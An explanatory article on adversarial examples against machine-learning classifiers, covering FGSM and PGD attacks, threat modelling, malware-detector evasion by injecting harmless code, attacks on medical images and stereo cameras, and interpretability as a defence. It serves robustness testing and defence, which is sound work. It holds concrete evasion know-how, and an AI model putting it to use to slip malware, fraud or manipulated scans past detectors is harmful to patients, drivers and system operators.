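# Adversarial attacks through small changes to input data, and how interpretability helps defend against them

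## What an adversarial example is and how models can be examined

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person would still give the altered and original versions the same label. The alteration may be a faint pattern across a whole photograph, a handful of repainted pixels, some innocent words added to a spam message, or one or two changed entries in a table. Researchers have built adversarial examples against models that recognise images, transcribe speech and filter email. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also describes cases outside the laboratory, in face recognition, phishing detection and malware classification.

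Most people who study these attacks are trying to defend against them. They attack their own models to learn how easily the models fail. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, can help because every successful attack changes the output through some series of steps inside the model, and a defender who can find those steps may be able to block the attack.

### From numbers to class scores

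Most of the research is on classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier receives a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer.

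The last layer produces one score per class. If h stands for the activations just before it, and w(c) for the row of weights belonging to class c, then

score of class c = w(c) · h,

which means each activation times its weight, all added together. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. A further formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Training sets the weights: an algorithm adjusts them again and again to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability.

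The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a dog scores 4.1 for "dog", 3.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "lorry", the margin is 0.5. When the margin is negative, the model misclassifies the input. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, writes the attacker's objective as the margin with its sign reversed, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct one. The attacker tries to make this quantity as large as possible.

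To do that efficiently the attacker needs to know which inputs matter. The gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes slightly. If the margin's gradient at some pixel is −2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.02. For a small change δ to the whole input, the effects add up:

change in margin ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that already computes gradients during training, delivers the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

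### The definition and three measures of change

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definition of an adversarial example. If f(x) is the class that the model assigns to input x, then an altered input x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example when the size of δ is at most ε and f(x′) differs from f(x). This is the untargeted version. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must equal a class the attacker has chosen. The perturbation budget ε limits how much of the input the attacker may change, and by how much.

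Besides satisfying the formula, an adversarial example must keep the same true class as the original input, which is harder to check than it looks. Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which the true class follows from simple sums over the inputs, so they could recompute it after every attack and count only the cases where it had not changed. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so researchers choose a small budget and assume that the true class stays the same.

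The size of a change can mean several things, and three measures dominate:

- **Largest single change (L∞).** The biggest of the values |δᵢ|. A budget of 0.01 lets the attacker move every input, but none by more than 0.01.
- **Total Euclidean change (L2).** The square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ², the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs.
- **Number of changed inputs (L0).** A count of the inputs that differ at all, whatever the amount. An attack under this budget is a sparse attack.

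*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) builds attacks for all three but does not rank them, because none matches human perception perfectly. For example, sliding a photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every pixel value, some of them a great deal, but a viewer hardly notices.

An adversarial example also does not have to use the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli call the belief that it does the main misconception about these attacks. Searching for the smallest change measures how sensitive a model is, but an attacker who may change an input by a certain amount has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. They will use the full amount to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. For a security assessment, Biggio and Roli therefore recommend setting a limit on the change, attacking as hard as that limit allows, and repeating this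 with larger limits to see how fast accuracy falls.

### Poisoning, noise and ordinary mistakes

NIST distinguishes evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attack happens. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a model after deployment, while poisoning attacks insert or modify training data so that the model learns something wrong. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. An adversarial example, in the sense used here, requires no access to training because it exploits a weakness already in the model.

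Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial change of the same size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gives the clearest early comparison, using MNIST digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from blank to full ink, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 percent. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero while leaving the digits easy to read.

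The same experiments show how adversarial examples differ from ordinary errors. One of the networks misclassified only 1.64 percent of unaltered test digits. Yet Szegedy and colleagues could find small changes that made it fail on every one of its training digits, all of which it had originally classified correctly. Test error estimates how often a model fails on inputs that occur naturally, but an attacker deliberately creates inputs that make it fail.

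### A linear example

A model with no hidden layers is enough to show how small changes add up. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and computes a single score,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀,

in which every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The model answers "A" if s is positive and "B" if it is negative. For an input that truly belongs to A, s is the margin, and the weights are its gradient. Take an input with s = 0.8.

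The harmful direction is down for an input with weight +0.1 and up for an input with weight −0.1. Moving one input by 0.01 in its harmful direction lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Moving all 1,000 inputs this way lowers the score by 1.0, to −0.2, which changes the answer to B. In an ordinary digital image with 255 brightness steps, 0.01 is about two and a half steps.

The attacker can get the same result by moving ten inputs by 1 each, since 10 × 0.1 × 1 is also 1.0. Each input needs room to move that far, so one with weight +0.1 has to start at 1, and one with weight −0.1 has to start at 0.

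| | Every input by 0.01 | Ten inputs by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Euclidean change (L2) | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| Number of changed inputs (L0) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shift in the score | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A defender who could keep every input within 0.02 of its true value would stop the attack that changes ten inputs, but not the one that makes small changes to many inputs. Limiting the number of altered inputs to twenty would stop the second attack but not the first. Calling a model robust therefore means little without specifying how changes are measured and how much change is allowed.

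The direction of each change matters as much as its size. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. When an attacker chooses the directions, changes of the same size shift the score about thirty times as far. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

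The linear model has the same gradient for every input, so the harmful directions never change. In a deep network, they differ between inputs and shift during the attack, because units switch on and off as the activations change. The effect of changing two pixels together also need not equal the sum of their separate effects. The gradient may be a good guide for a step of 0.01, but it often isn't for a step of 1 in a few pixels, so finding a sparse attack on a deep network is a separate search problem.

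### From spam filters to projected gradient descent

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004 and to work on spam, although interest in such attacks often seems to start with deep learning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier was naive Bayes, which adds up, over the words in a message, the logarithm of how much more likely each word is in spam than in legitimate mail. A message counts as spam if its total passes a threshold. Every change to the message has a cost for the spammer and lowers the total by a known amount, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold. If even that set costs more than the deception is worth, for example because the advertisement would no longer sell the product, the spammer leaves the message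 alone. This is already a sparse attack on a linear model, where the margin is the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold.

For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would resist attacks better than linear ones. Biggio and Roli recall a detector of malicious PDF files, published in 2013, whose makers could evade it with only 0.025 percent of their malicious samples. The makers credited the detector's nonlinearity, but their attack had been too weak. Later that year Biggio and others evaded both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks by following the classifier's gradient.

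Szegedy and colleagues reached the same idea independently, and by a different road. They wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign a chosen class l to an image:

minimise the Euclidean size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixels of x + r between 0 and 1.

An exact solution is impractical to compute for a deep network, so they used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for class l. They found such changes for every sample they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled a varied group of photographs "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples and found that these examples transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model often works against another. In one test they enlarged the changes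 to a standard deviation of 0.1 and gave the altered images of digits to a second network trained on entirely different images. It misclassified 43 percent of them, compared with 2.7 percent when the digits had random noise of the same size.

The optimisation was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

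Here J is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct class, and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every input with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On the linear model above, the attack that moves every input is FGSM with ε = 0.01, and no attack with the same limit per input does more damage. On a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most damaging attack, though often well. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused a deep network with no special defence to misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits.

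Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as a sign that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. A network built from rectified linear units is linear within each of many regions of its input space. The paper found that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. This is evidence against the explanation more than against the attack, since the loss can still rise along most of the path between the two inputs.

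It does suggest taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this repeated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test of a model's robustness. For a limit on the largest single change it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
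2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and move every input by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back: return any input that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values valid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Each step computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, use 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget in size, and five starting points. Biggio and Roli point out that security researchers had used projected gradients against other classifiers years before.

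Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst case by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist where gradients do not lead, so a model that passes the strong test of withstanding PGD may still fail on inputs PGD did not reach. Adversarial training defends a model by training it on inputs altered by such attacks, together with their correct labels.

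### Two kinds of interpretability

The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* lists interpretation as one way a defender can learn, before an attack, which inputs a model depends on. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, by Liu, Du and colleagues, distinguishes interpretation methods that relate a model's inputs directly to its outputs from those that examine the components in between.

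Attribution gives each input value a score for how much it contributed to an output. For images, people often display these scores as a heat map. The simplest method takes the gradient of the class score or probability. Liu and colleagues show that this method is closely related to an attack. With the usual loss, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the correct class's probability multiplied by a negative number, so FGSM moves each input value in the direction opposite to the sign of its attribution score.

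A gradient describes how a model's output responds only to very small changes in the input, so it can be near zero for an important pixel if the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's values in the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to approximately the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

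However, an input's contribution to the output is not the same as its vulnerability to attack. In the linear example, with a baseline of all zeros, an input's integrated-gradients score is its weight times its value, so an input of 0 scores 0. But if its weight is −0.1, an attacker can raise it to 1 and reduce the margin by 0.1. A defender who inspected only high-scoring inputs would miss this input.

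Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside the model. Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as a curved stroke or the language of a text. Much of the work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, and that the activations are roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Szegedy and colleagues had made a similar observation in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They found that images that strongly activated a random combination of units had as much in common as images that strongly activated a single unit.

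Researchers also study attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, and circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To check that a component matters, they use ablation, which means switching it off and seeing which outputs change. Finding the features is usually harder. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The final layer of a classifier is an exception, which Stevinson and colleagues use. Each class's row of weights is itself a direction, and activity along it raises the score for that class, so a defender can take these directions from the model and measure how far they overlap.

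## Deciding what an attacker could change and what harm would follow

Any classifier fails if an attacker can change its input without limit, so a defender has to decide which attacks matter before searching for decisive inputs or examining the model's internals. A threat model records that decision by specifying what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe. The defender can then replace the question "Is this model robust?" with one that can be tested, such as whether someone with an ordinary user account and 500 attempts can make a hospital's software mismeasure a nodule.

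### Goals, access and knowledge

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It divides attacks by goal into violations of availability, integrity and privacy. An availability attack keeps other people from using the system, for instance by sending it inputs that take unusually large amounts of time or energy to process. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Adversarial examples violate integrity because they make the model give wrong outputs.

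A threat model should also specify the wrong output the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer either avoid recognition or pass for another person. Avoiding recognition requires only an untargeted attack, but passing for a particular employee at a locked door requires a targeted one, which is usually harder to find.

The taxonomy lists six things an attacker may control or access: the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the test data, and queries to the model. Evasion requires control of the test data, meaning the inputs the deployed model receives. Query access lets the attacker submit inputs and see the model's answers. Some attackers can alter inputs or query the model, but not both. For example, a person can put a sticker on a road sign without being able to query the software in passing cars, and a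 clinician may be able to query a diagnostic model without being able to alter another patient's scan.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box access, with many gray-box cases in between. In a gray-box case, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or have data similar to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these use only the interface that ordinary users have.

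The access an attacker is assumed to have can decide the result of a test. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested a model that detects malaria in microscope images of blood cells. They had compressed its weights to 8-bit integers so that it would fit on a portable device. The model classified 97.90 percent of unaltered images correctly. PGD with full access to the model reduced accuracy to zero, while adversarial examples built on a substitute model reduced it only to 81.00 percent. The 81.00 percent figure applies only to the substitute they used, and a closer copy might lower accuracy further. When a model runs on devices in the field, a defender also has to consider that someone could take a device and read the weights from it.

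The threat model should also include the number of queries an attacker can make and what each answer reveals, such as a full set of scores or only the winning class. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) disputes how far such figures apply to commercial products. Papers had reported success rates above 95 percent within that number of queries, but the attacks worked less well against commercial cloud services. The paper attributes the gap to common mistakes that inflate the published results. A defender should therefore measure how many queries an attack needs against the deployed service, with its real preprocessing and outputs.

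The harm also depends heavily on who sees the input before anyone acts on it, which is not among the taxonomy's dimensions. A radiologist normally looks at a scan as well as at the software's reading of it, but a car brakes without anyone reviewing the camera frame first.

### What a file, a network flow or a road sign allows

Someone who can edit an image file can set each pixel to any value they like. Most other inputs come from an object, such as a program, and the attacker has to change the object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, work out what follows from this. Let z be the object and φ the procedure that turns it into the model's list of numbers, so that

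x = φ(z).

For an Android app, x might record which permissions the app requests and which web addresses it contains. The methods described so far find a change δ to this list. The attacker then needs a working app z′ for which φ(z′) = x + δ, which may not exist. The attacker also can't follow the gradient back to the app itself. Backpropagation reaches the pixels of an image, but with software it stops at the list x, because a program can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

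Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions that a realistic attack has to meet, and a threat model should answer each of them:

- **Available transformations.** What can the attacker do to the object? They may be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics.** What must the object still do? Malware that no longer steals anything has evaded detection to no purpose.
- **Plausibility.** Would the object look genuine to a person who inspected it?
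- **Robustness to preprocessing.** Does the change survive the steps that come before the model, such as image compression or the removal of unused code?

Meeting these conditions causes further changes that the attacker did not choose. A program that calls a new function also needs valid parameters and the libraries that the function depends on, and these alter other entries in the list. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as x + δ + η, where η stands for the side effects, which they call "side-effect features" (a feature is an entry in the model's input). The side effects do not follow the gradient, so they may help or hinder the attacker.

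Suppose a linear detector flags an app when its score is above zero, and a malicious app scores 0.9. Adding two entries with a weight of −0.5 each would, on their own, bring the score to −0.1 and hide the app. But if the code behind each entry needs a supporting component that raises the score by 0.1, each addition lowers the score by only 0.4. Two additions leave it at 0.1, so the attacker needs a third.

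Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that, under limits that every realistic object satisfies, an attack on the object can exist only if an attack on the list of numbers exists. A defender who shows that no permitted change to the list alters the answer therefore knows that no real object within those limits will alter it either. But finding a harmful change to the list does not prove that anyone could build the corresponding object.

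Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The targets were DREBIN, a linear malware detector, and a version of it hardened by spreading the weights more evenly. With full knowledge of the detector, their program copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, where it never ran. The program chose the pieces of code that lowered the score most, after accounting for their side effects. Except when the code-editing tool crashed, every malicious app that the detectors had caught now evaded them, typically after a few minutes of computing. The hardened detector forced the attack to change more entries, but this offered little protection, since nobody looks at the list of entries and changing more of them took the attacker almost no effort. A test that let the attacker change only a few entries (a small L0 budget) would have made the detector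 look much safer than it was.

If a network traffic detector receives the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the mean packet size, an attacker cannot change the mean alone, because it equals the total divided by the number of packets. An attack that treats the three values as independent will produce combinations that no real traffic could have. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies in which methods designed for images had this problem.

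A road sign is an object in the same sense. The attacker controls part of its surface but not the distance, angle, light or camera, and one fixed pattern has to work in many images. The printed eyeglass frames had similar constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the attack used only printable colours, used smooth transitions so that the frames looked ordinary, and had to work when the wearer turned their head. It still depended on the lighting and the distance to the camera.

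### Medical images

Studies of medical imaging have tested both very strong and very weak attackers. In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker with full access to the model. They trained three networks to detect cancer, one each on CT images of lung nodules, mammograms and brain MRI images. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of everyday things. They then attacked all five networks with PGD and two similar methods, limiting how much any single pixel could change. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD.

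| Images | No attack | Change of 0.001 | Change of 0.002 | Change of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.41 | 41.84 | 26.92 | 25.64 |
| Mammogram | 76.43 | 45.36 | 27.68 | 23.93 |
| MRI | 93.64 | 61.36 | 24.32 | 6.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.13 | 85.29 | 81.93 | 71.90 |
| MNIST | 99.13 | 99.06 | 99.05 | 99.01 |

The last column probably understates the damage to the medical models. The MRI accuracy of 6.36 percent is exactly 100 minus the original 93.64, and the mammogram and CT figures are within about a point of the same pattern. A two-class model would score this way if an attack reversed nearly every answer, because its original mistakes would become correct by accident. If that happened, the models misclassified nearly every image they had originally classified correctly.

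Whether an attacker could make such small changes depends on where they intervene. The paper's description of PGD implies a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.004 is about one step in an image with 255 steps. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, so saving the image in that format would round it away. The results for 0.001 therefore apply to an attacker who can alter the numbers after the software loads the image, or whose files store finer gradations.

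Joel and colleagues also used the attack to identify images that the model was more likely to get wrong even without an attacker. When they removed the fifth of the test images on which the model's answer was easiest to change, accuracy on the remaining, unaltered images rose by between 3.7 and 5.9 percentage points. They suggest sending the easily changed images to a radiologist.

An attacker may also prefer to leave most of a scan alone. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, cite earlier work that found altered medical images easy to detect because the changes spread far beyond the diseased area. Their own attack uses a second network to mark the lesion and changes only the pixels inside it:

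x′ = x + M · δ,

where M is 1 for pixels in the lesion and 0 elsewhere. A defender can put the same mask into a threat model to state which pixels may change, in addition to how many and by how much.

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, gave their attacker far less than Joel and colleagues did. Their model draws the outline of a thyroid nodule in an ultrasound image. The attacker can submit up to 500 images per video clip and see the outline that comes back, but knows nothing about the weights or the architecture. The study measures the overlap between the model's outline and a radiologist's with the Dice coefficient:

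Dice = 2 × (pixels inside both outlines) ÷ (pixels inside the first + pixels inside the second).

Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0. If each outline contains 100 pixels and they share 47, the score is 0.47.

One attack strengthens speckle, the natural grain of an ultrasound image, near the edge of the outline the model has drawn. The other splits the image into waves of different frequencies and shifts those in the middle range, which carry much of the tissue's texture. Both attacks try random settings and keep the most damaging result, without computing gradients.

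Dietrich and McShannon then tried three defences that leave the model unchanged. Denoising smooths the image before the model receives it. Randomised preprocessing averages the model's predictions for five randomly rescaled and blurred copies of the image. The ensemble also uses five altered copies, but gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority. The table gives the mean Dice score for 31 test nodules.

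| | No defence | Denoising | Randomised preprocessing | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Frequency attack | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The speckle attack lowered individual scores by 0.04 to 0.78. With the same number of queries, a general-purpose attack that changed single pixels in random order lowered the mean by only 0.01, so knowing how ultrasound images look helped the attacker more than a generic search did. Denoising recovered about 36 percent of the overlap lost to speckle. None of the defences' gains against the frequency attack was statistically significant. However, with 31 images, the study had less than a 5 percent chance of detecting effects as small as those it observed, so it remains unclear whether the defences help against that attack.

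The study favoured the attacker by comparing every attempt with the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker would rarely have. Dietrich and McShannon suggest that an attacker without the outline could instead push the model as far as possible from its own first answer. They also favoured the defender, because they built the altered images against the undefended model and did not adapt them to the defences, so the recoveries in the table are probably optimistic.

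The two medical studies also show how the budget affects which attacks a defender considers. The largest change to a pixel in the speckle attack was about 0.27, almost seventy times the 0.004 in the other study. A defender who considered only changes of up to 0.004 would have ruled out the speckle attack, even though it needs much less access than the other attack. Dietrich and McShannon report a structural similarity of 0.94 between the original and altered images, on a scale where 1 means identical, but they did not ask radiologists whether they could see the difference.

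### Road signs and stripes

In the best-known physical attack, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on road signs and made a classifier misread them from various positions. An attacker can find a pattern that works from many angles by optimising its average effect over a range of simulated views instead of its effect on one photograph. The result is limited evidence about cars, because a car's software first has to find the sign in the scene. Vassilev and colleagues note that this step is harder to attack, since the pattern has to succeed in several candidate boxes of different sizes.

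Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side, and more recent work by Sara Rampazzi's group found that repeated patterns can mislead these systems. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (University of Florida, 2026), published in September, describes how the researchers projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of the car closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The university's account shows that the effect occurs but gives no error sizes or success rates.

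The cause lies in how the two images are matched up. *DepthVanish* (2025), a separate study by Yun Xing and eight co-authors, sets it out. For a point x in the left image, the system looks for the shift d at which the right image matches best:

d* = the d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d).

Nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones, so depth is a constant divided by d. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

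C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for every whole number n, and several shifts fit almost equally well. Suppose that the constant is 84 and the correct shift 12 pixels, which gives a distance of 7 metres. With stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 16 matches about as well and gives 5.25 metres, and a shift of 8 gives 10.5 metres.

However, ambiguous matching does not always cause an error. When Xing and colleagues simply repeated a pattern inside a small patch, the system they tested estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. To mislead it, they had to optimise the gaps between the repeated parts. The optimised pattern misled two leading depth-estimation models and, they report, a commercial Intel RealSense camera in real conditions. The Florida group, by contrast, reports that a simple pattern worked, and that a small one can be enough if it is in the right place. The two groups tested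 different systems, so a manufacturer would have to try both kinds of pattern on its own cameras.

Both kinds of pattern are visible. A driver can see the stripes but has no reason to think of them as an attack, and the car may react before anyone could intervene. The attacker's budget should therefore specify how large a surface they can cover or light up, and from how far away, instead of requiring the change to be imperceptible.

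### How real attackers behave

The medical and driving results above all come from experiments, and records of actual attacks look different. ID.me, a US service that verifies people's identity by their faces, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. US prosecutors later described a man who had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

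Vassilev and colleagues distinguish real attacks from demonstrations. Researchers have evaded Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter, for example, but these demonstrations did not lead to attacks by criminals. The prominent real attacks in the taxonomy come from face recognition and phishing, and none comes from medicine or driving.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from records of this kind that real attackers use simple tactics and that research on optimised attacks has drifted away from practice. Their best evidence comes from a company's phishing detector, which compares the appearance of web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The makers of those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used optimisation. In May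 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited them to support the claim that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

However, the phishing sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would exclude an optimised attack that produced a wrong answer with high confidence. As Biggio and Roli pointed out, an attacker who can change the input more than evasion requires will aim for that high confidence. The evidence shows that simple methods are common and sometimes work, but it is weaker support for the claim that nobody uses other methods.

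An attacker also doesn't need gradients to exploit the weakness that gradients reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of computing which ones look promising. Dietrich and McShannon's attacks on ultrasound images work in much the same way. A defender can use a gradient attack to find out quickly whether harmful changes exist. If it finds some within a realistic budget, a patient attacker might find them by trial and error.

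How much effort to put into defending against an attack depends on how often it succeeds and how much each success costs, the two factors NIST uses to define risk. If a company loses $100 to each of 1,000 simple evasions a year, it loses $100,000 in total. An attack that happens once in fifty years but costs $10 million has an expected cost of $200,000 a year, twice as much. But nobody knows whether such an attack happens once in fifty years or once in five thousand, and a short record with no incidents can't show which.

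In medicine, motives for an attack are at least plausible. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) lists patients, healthcare providers and insurers among those whom a manipulated diagnosis could harm. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) predicts that attackers will emerge from competing interests in healthcare. These are predictions, and the case for acting is stronger for vehicles because it does not depend on attackers. Rampazzi points out that repeated patterns such as fences occur naturally, so the same error can happen by accident.

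It is reasonable to deal first with attacks that take little effort, since those are the ones on record, and then to use optimised attacks to measure how bad the worst case would be. That measurement is usually worth the effort when the worst case is a missed cancer or a car that brakes on a motorway, but it may not be when the worst case is a blocked advertisement.

### A threat model for one hospital system

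Suppose a hospital sends thyroid ultrasound images to an outside service, which outlines the nodule. The hospital's software calculates the nodule's size from the outline, and a radiologist compares that size with last year's. The details below are invented, but the limits follow Dietrich and McShannon's experiment where possible.

| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| What depends on the output? | The measured size helps the radiologist choose between a biopsy and another scan in a year. |
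| Who is the attacker? | Someone with a stolen staff account that can read and overwrite stored images. |
| What do they want? | A smaller outline, so that a growing nodule appears stable. |
| What do they know? | Not the weights. They can guess the architecture and train a substitute on public ultrasound images. |
| What can they observe? | The outline, without probabilities, for up to 500 queries per scan. |
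| What can they change? | Any pixel of the stored image before it goes to the service, but not the scanner or last year's measurement. |
| By how much? | Any number of pixels, as long as structural similarity stays at 0.94 or above and the grain still looks like ultrasound. |
| What must the change survive? | Rounding to whole brightness steps, and reduction from 802 × 1054 pixels to 256 × 256. |
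| Who sees the image? | The sonographer sees it live, before the change. The radiologist sees the altered version with the outline drawn on it. |
| What counts as a failure? | An error in size large enough to change the recommendation. |

Filling in the table changes how the hospital should run the test. An outline that moves sideways but keeps its size gets a low Dice score, although the measured diameter stays the same, so the hospital should attack the diameter directly. It should alter the full-size image and let the service shrink it, because Dietrich and McShannon worked with images that were already small, and shrinking might remove some of their changes. It should run the attack with any denoising the service uses switched on. It should also repeat the test with full access to a comparable model, in case the weights leak.

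The table also shows an easier attack. Someone who can overwrite stored images could replace this year's scan with last year's, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and no queries. The service could detect both the swapped scan and the altered pixels by checking a cryptographic signature, provided that the scanner signs each image together with the patient's identity and the date. Limiting each account to 50 queries per day would spread the 500 queries over ten days and give the hospital time to notice them, but it would not prevent the swap.

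## Finding the decisive inputs when the model's internals are known

A tester with full access to a model can estimate which inputs an attacker would gain most from changing. One backward pass gives the gradient of the margin with respect to every input, and the threat model specifies how far each input can move. Multiplying the two estimates how much an attacker could reduce the margin by changing that input alone.

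### A model with four inputs

Suppose a model classifies an example correctly with a margin of 0.9, and its four inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. To shrink the margin, the attacker lowers each input where the margin's gradient is positive, as far as 0, and raises each input where it is negative, as far as 1.

| Input | Value | Gradient of the margin | Room to move | Predicted fall in the margin |
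|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 (down) | 0.54 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 (up) | 0.56 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 (down) | 0.20 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 (down) | 0.15 |

Changing both A and B lowers the margin by a predicted 1.10, to −0.20, so the model makes a mistake. Changing only one input is not enough to cause the mistake. D has by far the steepest gradient but matters least, because it is already close to 0 and has almost no room to decrease.

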